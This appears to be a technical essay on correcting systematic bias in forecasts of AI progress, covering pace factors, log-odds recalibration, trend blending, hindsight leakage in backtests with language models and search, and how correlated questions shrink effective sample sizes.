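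Other benchmarks are not scored as percentages. For RE-Bench, Epoch AI calculates a theoretical maximum of 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that. A log-odds rule would first have to divide each score by the maximum, and it could not handle forecasts above 1.82.

### Pace factors

A pace factor multiplies the progress that a forecast implies. In the example, the log-odds are −1.15 for today's score of 24% and −0.41 for the forecast of 40%, so the panel expects a gain of 0.75. A factor of 1.2 increases the gain to 0.90, which gives a corrected forecast of 44%.

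A pace factor assumes that forecasters know the current score but underestimate the speed of progress by the same proportion on every question, so the correction grows with the progress they expect. If the current score is 24%, a forecast of 24% predicts no progress and stays unchanged, while a log-odds shift of 0.27 would raise it to 29%. A forecast of 90% rises to 95% with the pace factor and to 92% with the shift.

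Dividing the actual gain on past questions by the forecast gain gives an estimate of the factor. In AI Digest's survey, this ratio was 0.48 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.93 for Cybench, 1.37 for OSWorld and 1.04 for FrontierMath, using the starting scores after OpenAI announced o3. The average is 1.2, but no single factor fits all four benchmarks. The ratio also becomes unstable when forecasters expect almost no progress, because the divisor is close to zero.

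The result depends heavily on the starting score. FrontierMath's best score was 2% before the o3 announcement, and applying the same factor of 1.2 from there would turn 40% into 57%. Even the later figure of about 24% is questionable, because it came from OpenAI's own evaluation and the question resolved on Epoch AI's evaluations. The highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%, which gives a corrected forecast of 45% when used as the starting score.

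Revenue has no upper limit, so its pace factor uses ordinary logarithms. AI Digest gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, and their median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, 6.5 times the starting figure. The pace factor is the ratio of the logarithms, ln(6.5)/ln(3.4), or about 1.5. With the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, the factor is 1.7.

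For date forecasts, the equivalent rule divides the waiting time by the pace factor. Dividing by 1.25 turns two years into 1.6 and ten years into eight. This can never produce a date before the forecast was made, whereas subtracting a year from every forecast, because past ones were a year too late on average, would move a milestone forecast for six months from now into the past. Division also makes larger changes to distant dates, where errors have more room to grow. Rethink Priorities tested this kind of change on the 2016 researcher forecasts, dividing the waiting times by 1.2 or 1.5.

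The two versions of the rule are equivalent if the log-odds of a benchmark score rise at a steady rate. In that case, a pace factor of 1.2 means progress expected to take 12 months takes 10. Neither version changes a forecaster's probability that a milestone will never be reached.

### Remapping and widening distributions

Remapping moves a forecast by an amount that depends on the forecasters' stated uncertainty. If the outcomes of past questions centred on the 80th percentile of forecasters' distributions, the rule makes the stated 80th percentile the new median. In the example, that percentile is 55%, assuming the panel's distribution is a bell curve on the log-odds scale.

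The rest of the distribution has to move too, and one way to move it is to quadruple the odds of exceeding each score, because the odds of exceeding the 80th percentile are one to four and the rule makes them even. The stated 31st percentile then becomes the 10th and the stated 97th becomes the 90th, so the panel's range changes from 21%–63% to 32%–73%. This one-number version assumes the error is equally large, in log-odds, at every percentile. Estimating a separate correction for each percentile avoids that assumption but needs many more resolved questions.

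A more confident panel with the same 40% median might have an 80th percentile of 44%. Remapping would raise its median only to 44%, whereas a shift would raise both panels' medians by the same amount. Remapping makes sense if people who express more uncertainty also underestimate progress by more. It requires the full distributions, which published summaries often leave out, and it assumes the upper percentiles are more than rough guesses.

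Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, adjust a whole distribution using one number, γ. Their data come from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who divide their probability among several ranges of inflation, growth or unemployment. If F is the probability that the outcome falls in or below a given range and C is the number of ranges, the corrected probability F* satisfies:

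F*/(1 − F*) = [(C − 1) × F/(1 − F)]^γ / (C − 1)

In Han and Budescu's example, a forecaster in early 2001 gave a 65% probability that inflation would be in the lowest five of nine ranges. Inflation was 2.35%, in the sixth range. A γ of 0.62 fitted this result best. It lowered the 65% to 40% and improved the forecaster's score from 0.112 to 0.062, where lower is better. According to the formula, it also made the stated 78th percentile the new median. The improvement shows only how the method works, because Han and Budescu chose γ after they knew the outcome.

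The formula leaves a cumulative probability of 1/C unchanged. With nine ranges that is 11%, so the formula changed both the median and the spread. With two ranges it would be 50%, and a γ below 1 would widen the distribution around its median.

A pure widening rule keeps the median at 40% and multiplies the distance of every other percentile from it, so a factor of 1.5 stretches the panel's range to 14%–73%. You can choose the factor so that 80% ranges would have contained 80% of past outcomes. The rule assumes that forecasters are overconfident but not systematically too high or too low.

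Poor coverage can also result from forecasts that are too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, only 70% of the 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey contained the result on Cybench. The median forecast was also 20 points too low. Widening the ranges would have added probability to low scores as well as high ones, and left the median unchanged.

### Recalibrating probabilities

For yes-or-no questions, the standard method multiplies the forecast's log-odds by a slope and adds an intercept. Researchers call this Platt scaling, logistic recalibration or the linear log-odds function. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave the forecast unchanged. A slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50% (known as extremizing), and a slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%. The intercept raises or lowers all the probabilities.

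The slope and intercept can work against each other. A slope of 1.5 alone lowers a probability of 40% to 35%, and adding an intercept of 0.27 raises it to 42%. The intercept here changes the predicted probability of an event, unlike a shift applied to a benchmark forecast, which changes the predicted score.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues studied the slope on its own in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Their formula is p^a/(p^a + (1 − p)^a), which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. They argue that averaged forecasts are too close to 50% for two reasons. If the best possible forecast is 99%, individual errors can go much further down than up, so they lower the average. People also keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they lack information, although the group as a whole may have it. Using the median avoids the first problem but not the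 second.

They tested this on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project:

| Forecasters | Average used | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

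As Baron and colleagues' explanation predicts, medians needed less correction than means, and experts needed less than non-experts. But they fitted and scored each slope on the same questions, so the reported gains are probably too large. Their model also assumes that individual errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. If a whole group underestimates AI progress, extremizing can add to the error, as in the olympiad example. A slope of 1.78, for instance, would lower a 40% forecast to 33%.

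*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also used a single parameter. Its method outperformed several widely used ways of combining forecasts when tested on over 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The paper describes the method as robust against overfitting (mistaking chance features of the data for lasting patterns).

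Pushing forecasts away from 50% is questionable when 50% is not a sensible starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) recommends including the probability that applies before anyone adds their own information, and notes that earlier methods assumed this was 50% or left it out. Suppose 20% of similar AI milestones arrive by their deadlines. A forecast of 40% is then unusually high, so a slope of 1.5 measured from 20% raises it to 52%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose a similar correction for numerical forecasts, which moves their average further from the mean expected beforehand.

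Turner and colleagues (2014) tested the slope and intercept together, as Han and Budescu describe. They used 176 resolved questions about whether an event would happen by a deadline, and compared correcting each person's forecast before averaging with correcting the average. Correcting each forecast and then averaging the log-odds reduced the Brier score by 26.7% compared with a plain average. The fitted slope was 1.16 and the intercept was −0.70, which would turn one person's 40% into 24%.

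The negative intercept means people overestimated the chance of the events. Metaculus users also overestimated it on early yes-or-no AI questions, but AI Digest's respondents underestimated OpenAI's risk levels. There is no reason to expect an intercept learned from one set of questions to suit another.

The test kept fitting and scoring separate by dividing the questions into ten random groups and scoring each group with a rule fitted to the other nine. However, a random division, unlike a cut-off date, lets questions that resolved later influence the correction of earlier forecasts.

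### Blending with a trend

Blending averages the forecast with a simple extrapolation of past results. If the panel forecasts 40%, the extrapolation gives 60%, and both get equal weight, the blended forecast is 50%. This rule raises forecasts that are below the trend and lowers those above it.

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five procedures for estimating the weights. Two gave more accurate combinations than either the individual forecasting methods or an unweighted average. Combining forecasts is appealing for AI questions partly because people sometimes neglect trends. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons and suggests that some underestimated Cybench scores because they emphasised the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating past scores. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median also failed to beat the trend algorithm.

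But a trend can be a poor guide just after a jump. After o3 raised the best FrontierMath score, Epoch AI's reviewer expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable. The score reached 40.7%. Giving equal weight to the survey's median of 40% and an extrapolation of 75% would have produced a forecast of 59%. Fitting a trend also requires choosing which scores to include, when to start and what curve to use, and each choice adds flexibility even if the formula has only one weight.

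### Separate corrections and limited data

AI Digest's results suggest that benchmarks, revenue, risk thresholds and social effects need different corrections. The corrections for revenue and public concern, for example, would have to go in opposite directions.

The three questions about OpenAI's risk levels show how little data some of these corrections would have. All three events happened, so a larger upward shift always fits better. The best-fitting shift is infinite and would turn every future forecast about risk levels into 100%.

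More flexible rules can describe real differences between questions, but they can also fit more chance patterns. A rule with a separate shift and widening factor for each of the four question types has eight quantities to estimate from the survey's ten resolved questions. Even with 40 independent questions, dividing them equally among the four types would make each correction twice as uncertain as a single correction fitted to all 40, if the errors were equally variable. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that complex models need large data sets, which human experts can rarely provide, and that simple averages usually do better.

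Fitting a rule can also involve more flexibility than the number of quantities in its formula suggests. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites the freedom to choose the slope as a reason to be sceptical of extremizing. Someone who tries all seven types of rule and keeps the best has also used the data to choose the type, even if the winning rule has only one number to estimate.

Turner and colleagues also tried a version with a separate slope and intercept for each forecaster. Its average score was slightly better than the shared version's, but it was less accurate on 131 of the 176 questions. They concluded that the small gain did not justify the extra complexity, even though they had far more questions than any AI survey has. A compromise is to estimate a correction for each type of question and shrink it towards zero when it is based on only a few questions.

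## How does knowledge of the outcomes leak into a rule?

Sorting questions by date prevents the simplest leaks, in which a rule uses answers that nobody had when people made the held-out forecasts. Other leaks are harder to stop because anyone who designs a rule today knows that AI progress surprised forecasters, and language models learn about past outcomes from their training data.

### Using only answers that existed

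A rule tested on AI Digest's survey for 2025, which opened on 30 November 2024, can't use the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. Participants in the 2022 tournament had forecast that result two years before the survey, but AI systems didn't reach gold level until July 2025.

Metaculus' question about the informatics olympiad dated from 2022 and resolved to 3 February 2025. That was only two weeks after the survey closed, but the rule can't use that answer either.

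Later survey respondents had seen more results, including those for OpenAI's o3 model, so the cut-off should be the survey's first day unless the backtest has the date of each response.

Turner and colleagues divided questions at random, which ignores these dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that machine learning researchers normally split data without regard to order, but a backtest needs all its training data to come before its test data.

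A random split also tends to put questions affected by the same surprise in both the training and test sets. ChatGPT met five milestones from AI Impacts' 2022 survey much earlier than forecast. If a coin toss assigned each of the five to training or testing, all five would land in the same set about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of splits, the rule would be fitted to some of these milestones and then score well on the rest.

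Researchers in finance deal with this by purging, or removing training questions whose waiting periods (from forecast to answer) overlap those of the held-out questions. The waiting period for the mathematics olympiad ran from mid-2022 to July 2025, and the one for the survey's FrontierMath question ran from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. The same improvements in mathematical reasoning could have raised both results during the months when the two periods overlapped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, warns that overlap between correlated series makes evaluations too optimistic.

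If every training answer is known before the first held-out forecast, no training question's waiting period overlaps with a held-out question's, so there is nothing to purge. Purging matters when analysts have so little data that they also train on rounds after the held-out one. They often leave an extra gap after the held-out period, called an embargo, because an event can keep affecting results after a question resolves. But nobody could have used a rule trained on later rounds when the held-out forecasts were made. AI questions also often take years to resolve, so purging may leave few to train on.

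### Early answers and revised figures

Sorting by date creates its own bias, because a question with a deadline can resolve "yes" early but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and four have arrived by a cut-off in 2025. Only those four have resolved, so the average signed error is +0.5 and the rule will raise later forecasts. If none of the other six arrives, the average error over all ten is −0.1.

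Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published tests of language models. One set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early as a "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in the set were of this kind. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked at evaluation time. For a correction rule, this means selecting training questions whose deadlines had passed by the cut-off, whether or not the event happened.

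Date questions need extra care because an analyst can turn them into yes-or-no questions with any deadline. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted the year of the olympiad gold medal. An analyst who already knows about the medal can guarantee a "yes" by choosing a 2025 deadline. It is fairer to set the same deadlines, such as the end of each year, for every date question in the round.

Outcomes can also change after publication. Epoch AI's revision of OSWorld's 2025 result raised the average log-odds error on the survey's four benchmarks scored in per cent from +0.19 to +0.27. A backtest of a rule from before the revision would have to use +0.19.

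A question's status can also change. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) expected the survey's question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework it relied on. Epoch AI later reported it as a "yes". Counting it raises the average signed error on the risk questions from +0.38 to +0.48.

Finance has the same problem. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its reported 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a test on today's data would use numbers that investors didn't have at the time.

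### Testing from several dates

A single cut-off date gives only one test, and the result may depend on events in the following year. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successive dates. At each date, the analyst estimates the rule from the answers available by then, applies it to the next round of questions and records whether the forecasts improved. Tashman (2000) recommends this approach in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, along with re-estimating the method at each date and using several test periods.

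For AI forecasts, the dates could look like this:

| Held-out forecasts | Cut-off | New training answers | Answers that came too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | June 2022 | 64 Metaculus questions resolved by July 2021 | Later answers from Open Philanthropy's tournament |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 30 November 2024 | Open Philanthropy's tournament up to June 2023; AI Impacts milestones scored in 2023 | 2022 tournament's scores for 2024; both olympiads |
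| LEAP's first survey | June 2025 | Informatics olympiad; any scores for 2024 settled by then | Mathematics olympiad |
| LEAP's spring 2026 survey | April 2026 | Mathematics olympiad; AI Digest's survey for 2025 | LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 |

The analyst also has to decide whether to keep all past answers at each date or only recent ones. Keeping them all provides more data, but dropping older ones helps if the bias has changed. This choice could determine whether the rule corrects anything, because AI Impacts' 2016 survey showed no underestimation and its 2022 survey showed a lot.

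Separate test periods are only useful if the forecasts were also made on separate dates. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about US politics in 2025, forecast in September 2024. Many of the answers depended on the presidential election that November, so a forecaster who assumed the right winner would have looked skilled on all of those. Splitting the questions by resolution month would not have helped. Similarly, a single model release can raise the scores on several benchmarks that a panel forecast in the same month.

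### Choices made with hindsight

Sorting questions by date doesn't remove the analyst's own knowledge of the outcomes. Someone who builds a rule in 2026 has probably heard that benchmark scores rose faster than forecast and hardware improved more slowly than forecast. Even if they keep the excluded outcomes out of the formula, they can use this knowledge when deciding whether to correct benchmarks separately, leave hardware out, or train on AI Impacts' 2022 survey instead of the 2016 one.

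The case for a separate benchmark correction comes largely from Open Philanthropy's tournament, where the bias appeared only after an analyst divided 69 answered questions by subject. A correction based on those questions has to be tested on different ones.

Even a small choice can change the size of a correction. On SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest's respondents forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. A pace factor also needs a starting score. Epoch AI lists 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3. However, Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the 71.7%, because it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. They report that the best accepted score rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024. Dividing actual progress by forecast progress gives six possible pace factors:

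| Starting score | Factor in log-odds | Factor in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 62% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 71.7% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Each starting score is defensible. The first respondents saw 55%, the question's rules support 62%, and 71.7% was the best public sign of what the next models could do. But the choice affects the corrected forecast. If a panel expects a benchmark score to rise from 24% to 40%, multiplying the rise in log-odds by 0.69 lowers the forecast to 35%, and multiplying it by 0.48 lowers the forecast to 31%.

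All six factors are below 1, so each at least indicates that respondents expected too much progress on this benchmark. Other choices, such as whether to assume a 90% ceiling for its scores, can determine whether there is a correction.

Knowledge of the outcomes can leak into a rule even when everyone acts in good faith. An analyst who expects to find underestimation will probably look harder for mistakes in the data if the first result shows no underestimation. They might find and fix a real problem, such as an outdated starting score. But if they would not have looked for that problem after a result they liked, the bias correction still ends up too large.

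### Trying many rules

Testing many rules and reporting the best one is called data snooping. If 20 useless rules each have an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

A backtest can easily reach 20 rules. Three starting scores, two scales, two ways to group the questions and two choices of past rounds make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24. Their results would be correlated, so the chance of at least one false success would be lower than for 24 independent rules, but probably still well above 5%. The choice of past rounds can be a problem on its own. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that repeating a test with different amounts of past data can amount to data snooping, and propose tests that account for the whole range of amounts.

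The simplest protection is to require stronger evidence for each rule. With 20 rules, testing each at a significance level of 0.25% (5% divided by 20) keeps the overall risk of a false success at or below 5%.

A handful of questions can't provide such evidence. Suppose a useless rule has an even chance of improving each forecast, and the questions are independent. It will improve five forecasts out of five with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. That result would pass a 5% test if the analyst tried only one rule, but not if the rule was the best of 20. Passing would then take nine improvements out of nine, and AI Digest's survey has only five benchmarks.

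White's Reality Check (2000) is less strict because it allows for similarity between the rules. It estimates how well the best rule would do by luck if none of the rules were better than leaving the forecasts alone. The analyst calculates every rule's improvement in every test period, then resamples the periods many times. For each resample, they subtract each rule's original average so that no rule has a real advantage, and record the best result. If the actual winner beats 95% of these results, luck is an unlikely explanation.

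There is very little AI forecast data to resample. The same surprises affect questions from the same round, so the analyst should resample whole rounds, and drawing from three rounds with replacement gives only ten distinct combinations. The method also requires the results of every failed rule.

Another method, which Bailey and colleagues (2015) introduced for investment strategies, estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. The analyst divides the results into an even number of blocks, picks the rule that performs best on half of them, and checks how it ranks on the other half. They repeat this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. The estimate is the share of splits in which the chosen rule ranks in the bottom half of the rules on the blocks that weren't used to pick it.

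Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 divisions, but four forecast rounds allow only six, so the estimate can change only in steps of 17 percentage points. Some divisions also involve choosing the rule on later rounds and testing it on earlier ones. With so few rounds, a high estimate would be a useful warning, but a low one would not be very reassuring.

### What language models already contain

Knowledge of the answers may leak into a rule when an analyst uses a language model to get around the shortage of data. The analyst could have the model forecast hundreds of old AI questions, compare the forecasts with the answers, and estimate a correction from the errors. They could also have a model propose the rule itself. The leak may occur with either method.

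*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes leakage through a model's weights, which store what it learned in training, from leakage through its inputs, such as search results. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example of the first kind from economics. Given a Federal Reserve statement from 2021, a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation then rose instead of inferring it from the statement. Similarly, if a model with 2026 training data proposes a correction for benchmark forecasts as of 2022, the correction could reflect the results of the following four years.

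Using only questions that resolved after a model's stated training cutoff reduces the risk, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally gave no details of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the exact date. The model might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit, so the result isn't proof of leakage. They suggest adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date as the cutoff.

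Leakage is particularly awkward for bias correction because it can hide the bias. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, represent a leaked forecast as a mixture:

P = (1 − w) × H + w × Y

Suppose the model's forecast is (1 − w)H + wY, where H is the forecast it would have made without the leak, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), and w is the weight on the leaked information. The leak then multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)², so a weight of 0.3 removes 51% of the error and a weight of 0.5 removes 75%. The gain is largest on questions whose outcomes were surprising and well covered in the training data. The formula is an assumption, and it excludes leaked information that misleads the model.

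The biggest AI surprises are this kind of question. Suppose a model would have given the olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, as the superforecasters did. With a weight of 0.3 on the known outcome, its forecast becomes 32%, and the signed error falls from +0.98 to +0.68. On a question where it would have given 5% to something that didn't happen, the same weight only changes the error from −0.05 to −0.035. The forecasts affected by the leak therefore show less underestimation than the model's real forecasts would, and a correction learned from them would be too weak for live questions.

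The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, but a gap can appear without a leak. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

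Two better methods than the usual check have been proposed. One looks for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, and the other compares the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. On leading models, these methods found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual check would have made look suspicious. So not every backtest with a language model leaks, but showing that one is free of leakage takes many questions. *Reading or Remembering?* similarly reports that in economics, comparing forecast accuracy with and without the suspect model takes more data than a macroeconomic series provides.

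### Leaks through search

Many forecasting systems also search the web, which can expose even a model with clean training data to the answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions by searching only for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer directly. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

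El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which a search had turned up a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as without any search, and 0.108 with the pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because they selected these 93 for their leaks. The same model judged which pages leaked, and its ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample.

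Some leaks were hard to spot. One page about missile launches first appeared in 2017, but it included launches up to 2023 because its publisher kept updating it. An article from 2016 had no later information in its text, but a list of related articles next to it mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023.

The leaks were also more common for older questions. On Google, about 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. This is a problem for correction rules, because they have to be trained on the older questions.

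Even after removing pages with later information, a backtest can leak knowledge of the outcomes through search rankings, because today's search engines rank old pages using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "wuhan" to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Old human forecasts can leak too. Since May 2023, people have been betting on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model finds those odds and copies them, its error is partly the crowd's error. A correction learned from that error would then be weak evidence of the model's own bias.

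*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four safeguards. It filters searches by date, uses a language model to screen the results for leaks, restricts other tools to earlier data, and blocks the websites used to resolve the questions.

Saving the evidence before anyone knows the answers prevents leaks through search, though not through a newer model's training data. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions by 2 October 2025, collected web research for them later that month, and resolved them in January 2026. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after the research was collected, but the team could still test the model on the saved material without exposing it to later web pages.

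### Backtested bots on live questions

Forecasting bots can perform very differently in backtests than on live questions. Most claims that bots match top human forecasters have relied on questions that had already resolved, and nobody has reliably reproduced those results on large sets of live questions.

One of these claims depended on a correction rule. Phan and colleagues (2024) reported that their bot had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Before they recalibrated the bot's probabilities, its score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. They didn't recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, checked the result informally and found that it did not hold on a different set of questions.

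Alur, Stadie and colleagues provide better evidence in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Their system's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on resolved questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. They checked their search results for leaks and also ran a live test, in which answers can't leak. However, the live test covered only 64 prediction markets and compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters.

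Live results up to May 2026 don't support the claim that bots match the best humans. Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The professionals won all four, though one margin was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026, they were still ahead of every individual bot on Metaculus' leaderboard.

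The gap between bots and professional forecasters may close soon. In Metaculus' spring 2026 cup, one bot's score placed it 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, but only 33rd of 54 among those who answered most of the questions. Using a simple extrapolation, Metaculus projects that bots will overtake the professionals around June 2027.

Leakage is only one possible reason for the difference. The backtests also used small samples, and some questions are easier for bots than others. All of these problems affect a correction rule in the same way, so a rule that succeeds on old questions still needs to be confirmed on new ones.

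### Metaculus' question about its own bias

In 2023, Metaculus came close to setting up such a test. An analyst had just found that its users underestimated benchmark progress in Open Philanthropy's tournament. A Metaculus employee asked him how much of this might be chance, and how likely it was to recur on a similar number of new benchmark questions. The analyst replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmarks so far, but less sure that this would continue, because forecasters might have learned from it or AI progress might slow down.

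Metaculus then opened a public question on how much its community would continue to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. It told users to predict an average of about 0.5 if they expected well-calibrated forecasts, higher if they expected more underestimation, and lower if they expected overestimation, perhaps because the community overreacted to the analysis. The scale appears to be the outcome percentile divided by 100. With 20 independent questions, a well-calibrated community would average between 0.37 and 0.63 about 95% of the time, so only a fairly strong bias would be distinguishable from chance.

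This was a good way to test for a lasting bias, because the group, the subject and the measure were public before the answers were known. But Metaculus encouraged users to change their benchmark forecasts if the new question pointed to a bias. An average near 0.5 could then mean that the original bias arose by chance, or that users had corrected it.

There appears to be no published resolution, so it remains unclear whether the bias continued on those questions.

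### Fixing the rule in advance

The best protection against hindsight is to register the rule by publishing a dated copy before the held-out forecasts begin. "Raise benchmark forecasts to reflect past underestimation" is too vague because it leaves every important choice open, whereas "Add 0.27 to the log-odds of the median forecast on every benchmark scored in per cent" leaves far fewer. The registration should also state the training questions, the source of any starting score, the measure of success, and how revised results and annulled questions will be handled.

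Registering a rule after the forecasts are made but before the official answers are released is often too late. By September 2026, the best FrontierMath score was already far above most of LEAP's forecasts for the end of the year. Anyone who registers an upward correction in October already knows it will help on that question. A clean test requires a rule that is public before a new round of forecasting opens, such as a round about the end of 2027.

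Organisers can help by archiving each forecast with its date, its full distribution and the information forecasters saw. AI Digest, for example, updated the reference scores in its survey several weeks after the survey opened. Without a record of both versions, nobody can tell which starting score a respondent had in mind.

Analysts should also keep a log of every rule they try, including the failures. The log shows whether a successful rule was the only one tried or the best of 24, and White's method requires it. Even a complete log omits rules the analyst never tried because published results made them look hopeless, such as lowering all benchmark forecasts. Registering a rule for a future round avoids this problem because nobody can yet use the answers to rule out options.

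## How much can a few dozen connected questions show?

Registering a rule in advance keeps hindsight out of a backtest, but the result can still be luck. Luck matters more when there are few independent questions. Forecasts on AI questions tend to miss in the same direction at the same time, so 40 of these questions may contain no more information than 18 unrelated ones.

### Why AI questions miss together

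A new AI model usually improves on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google released Gemini 3 with a table of record results on nineteen benchmarks. If forecasters didn't expect a model that good, their forecasts will have been too low on most of the nineteen.

Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between 17 benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks always rank models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject, such as coding, and 0.68 for those on different subjects. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests that also found an average correlation of 0.73, but it cites other studies that found three or eight separate abilities. Anthropic's Claude models, for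 example, have been better at computer tasks than their general ability suggests and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A surprisingly good Claude model might therefore raise the top score on OSWorld but not on FrontierMath.

These correlations probably overstate how closely forecast errors are related. Epoch AI explains that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation. Forecasters already know that newer models score higher, so only the unexpected part of the improvement produces errors.

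Errors can also be related because the same people made the forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most questions in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were positively correlated, so someone who expected fast progress on one measure tended to expect it on others. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. A panel with a different mix of outlooks would have had different medians on many questions at once.

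One mistaken belief can skew forecasts on different subjects. According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects a similar belief partly explains why respondents underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

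### How many independent questions a round contains

A simple formula converts related questions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose *n* questions fall into clusters of *m*, and the errors of any two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of *r*. The effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. A correlation of *r* between errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, because each error is correlated with the other *m* − 1. When *r* is positive, the average is as uncertain as one from fewer independent questions. Each cluster counts as *m* questions if *r* is 0 and as one question if *r* is 1.

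The table applies the formula to AI Digest's survey and to the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. Nobody has measured *r* for either, so the table shows a range.

| Questions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's 5 benchmarks, one cluster | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| AI Digest's 10 resolved questions, one cluster | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
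| Open Philanthropy's 69 resolved questions, clusters of 5 | 49 | 31 | 23 | 18 |
| The same 69 questions, one cluster | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Adding questions to a cluster soon helps very little. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling AI Digest's questions from five to ten raises the effective number only from 2.3 to 2.7, and even an unlimited number of questions would raise it only to 1/0.3 = 3.3. Open Philanthropy's tournament probably lies between the last two rows, because its questions varied widely in subject and time to resolution.

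Clustering can weaken a finding that looked solid. The analyst who found that forecasters underestimated benchmarks in that tournament reported that benchmarks differed from the other subjects at the 1% significance level, but the test treated the questions as independent. If the questions were in clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, a result exactly at the 1% level would instead be at about the 8% level.

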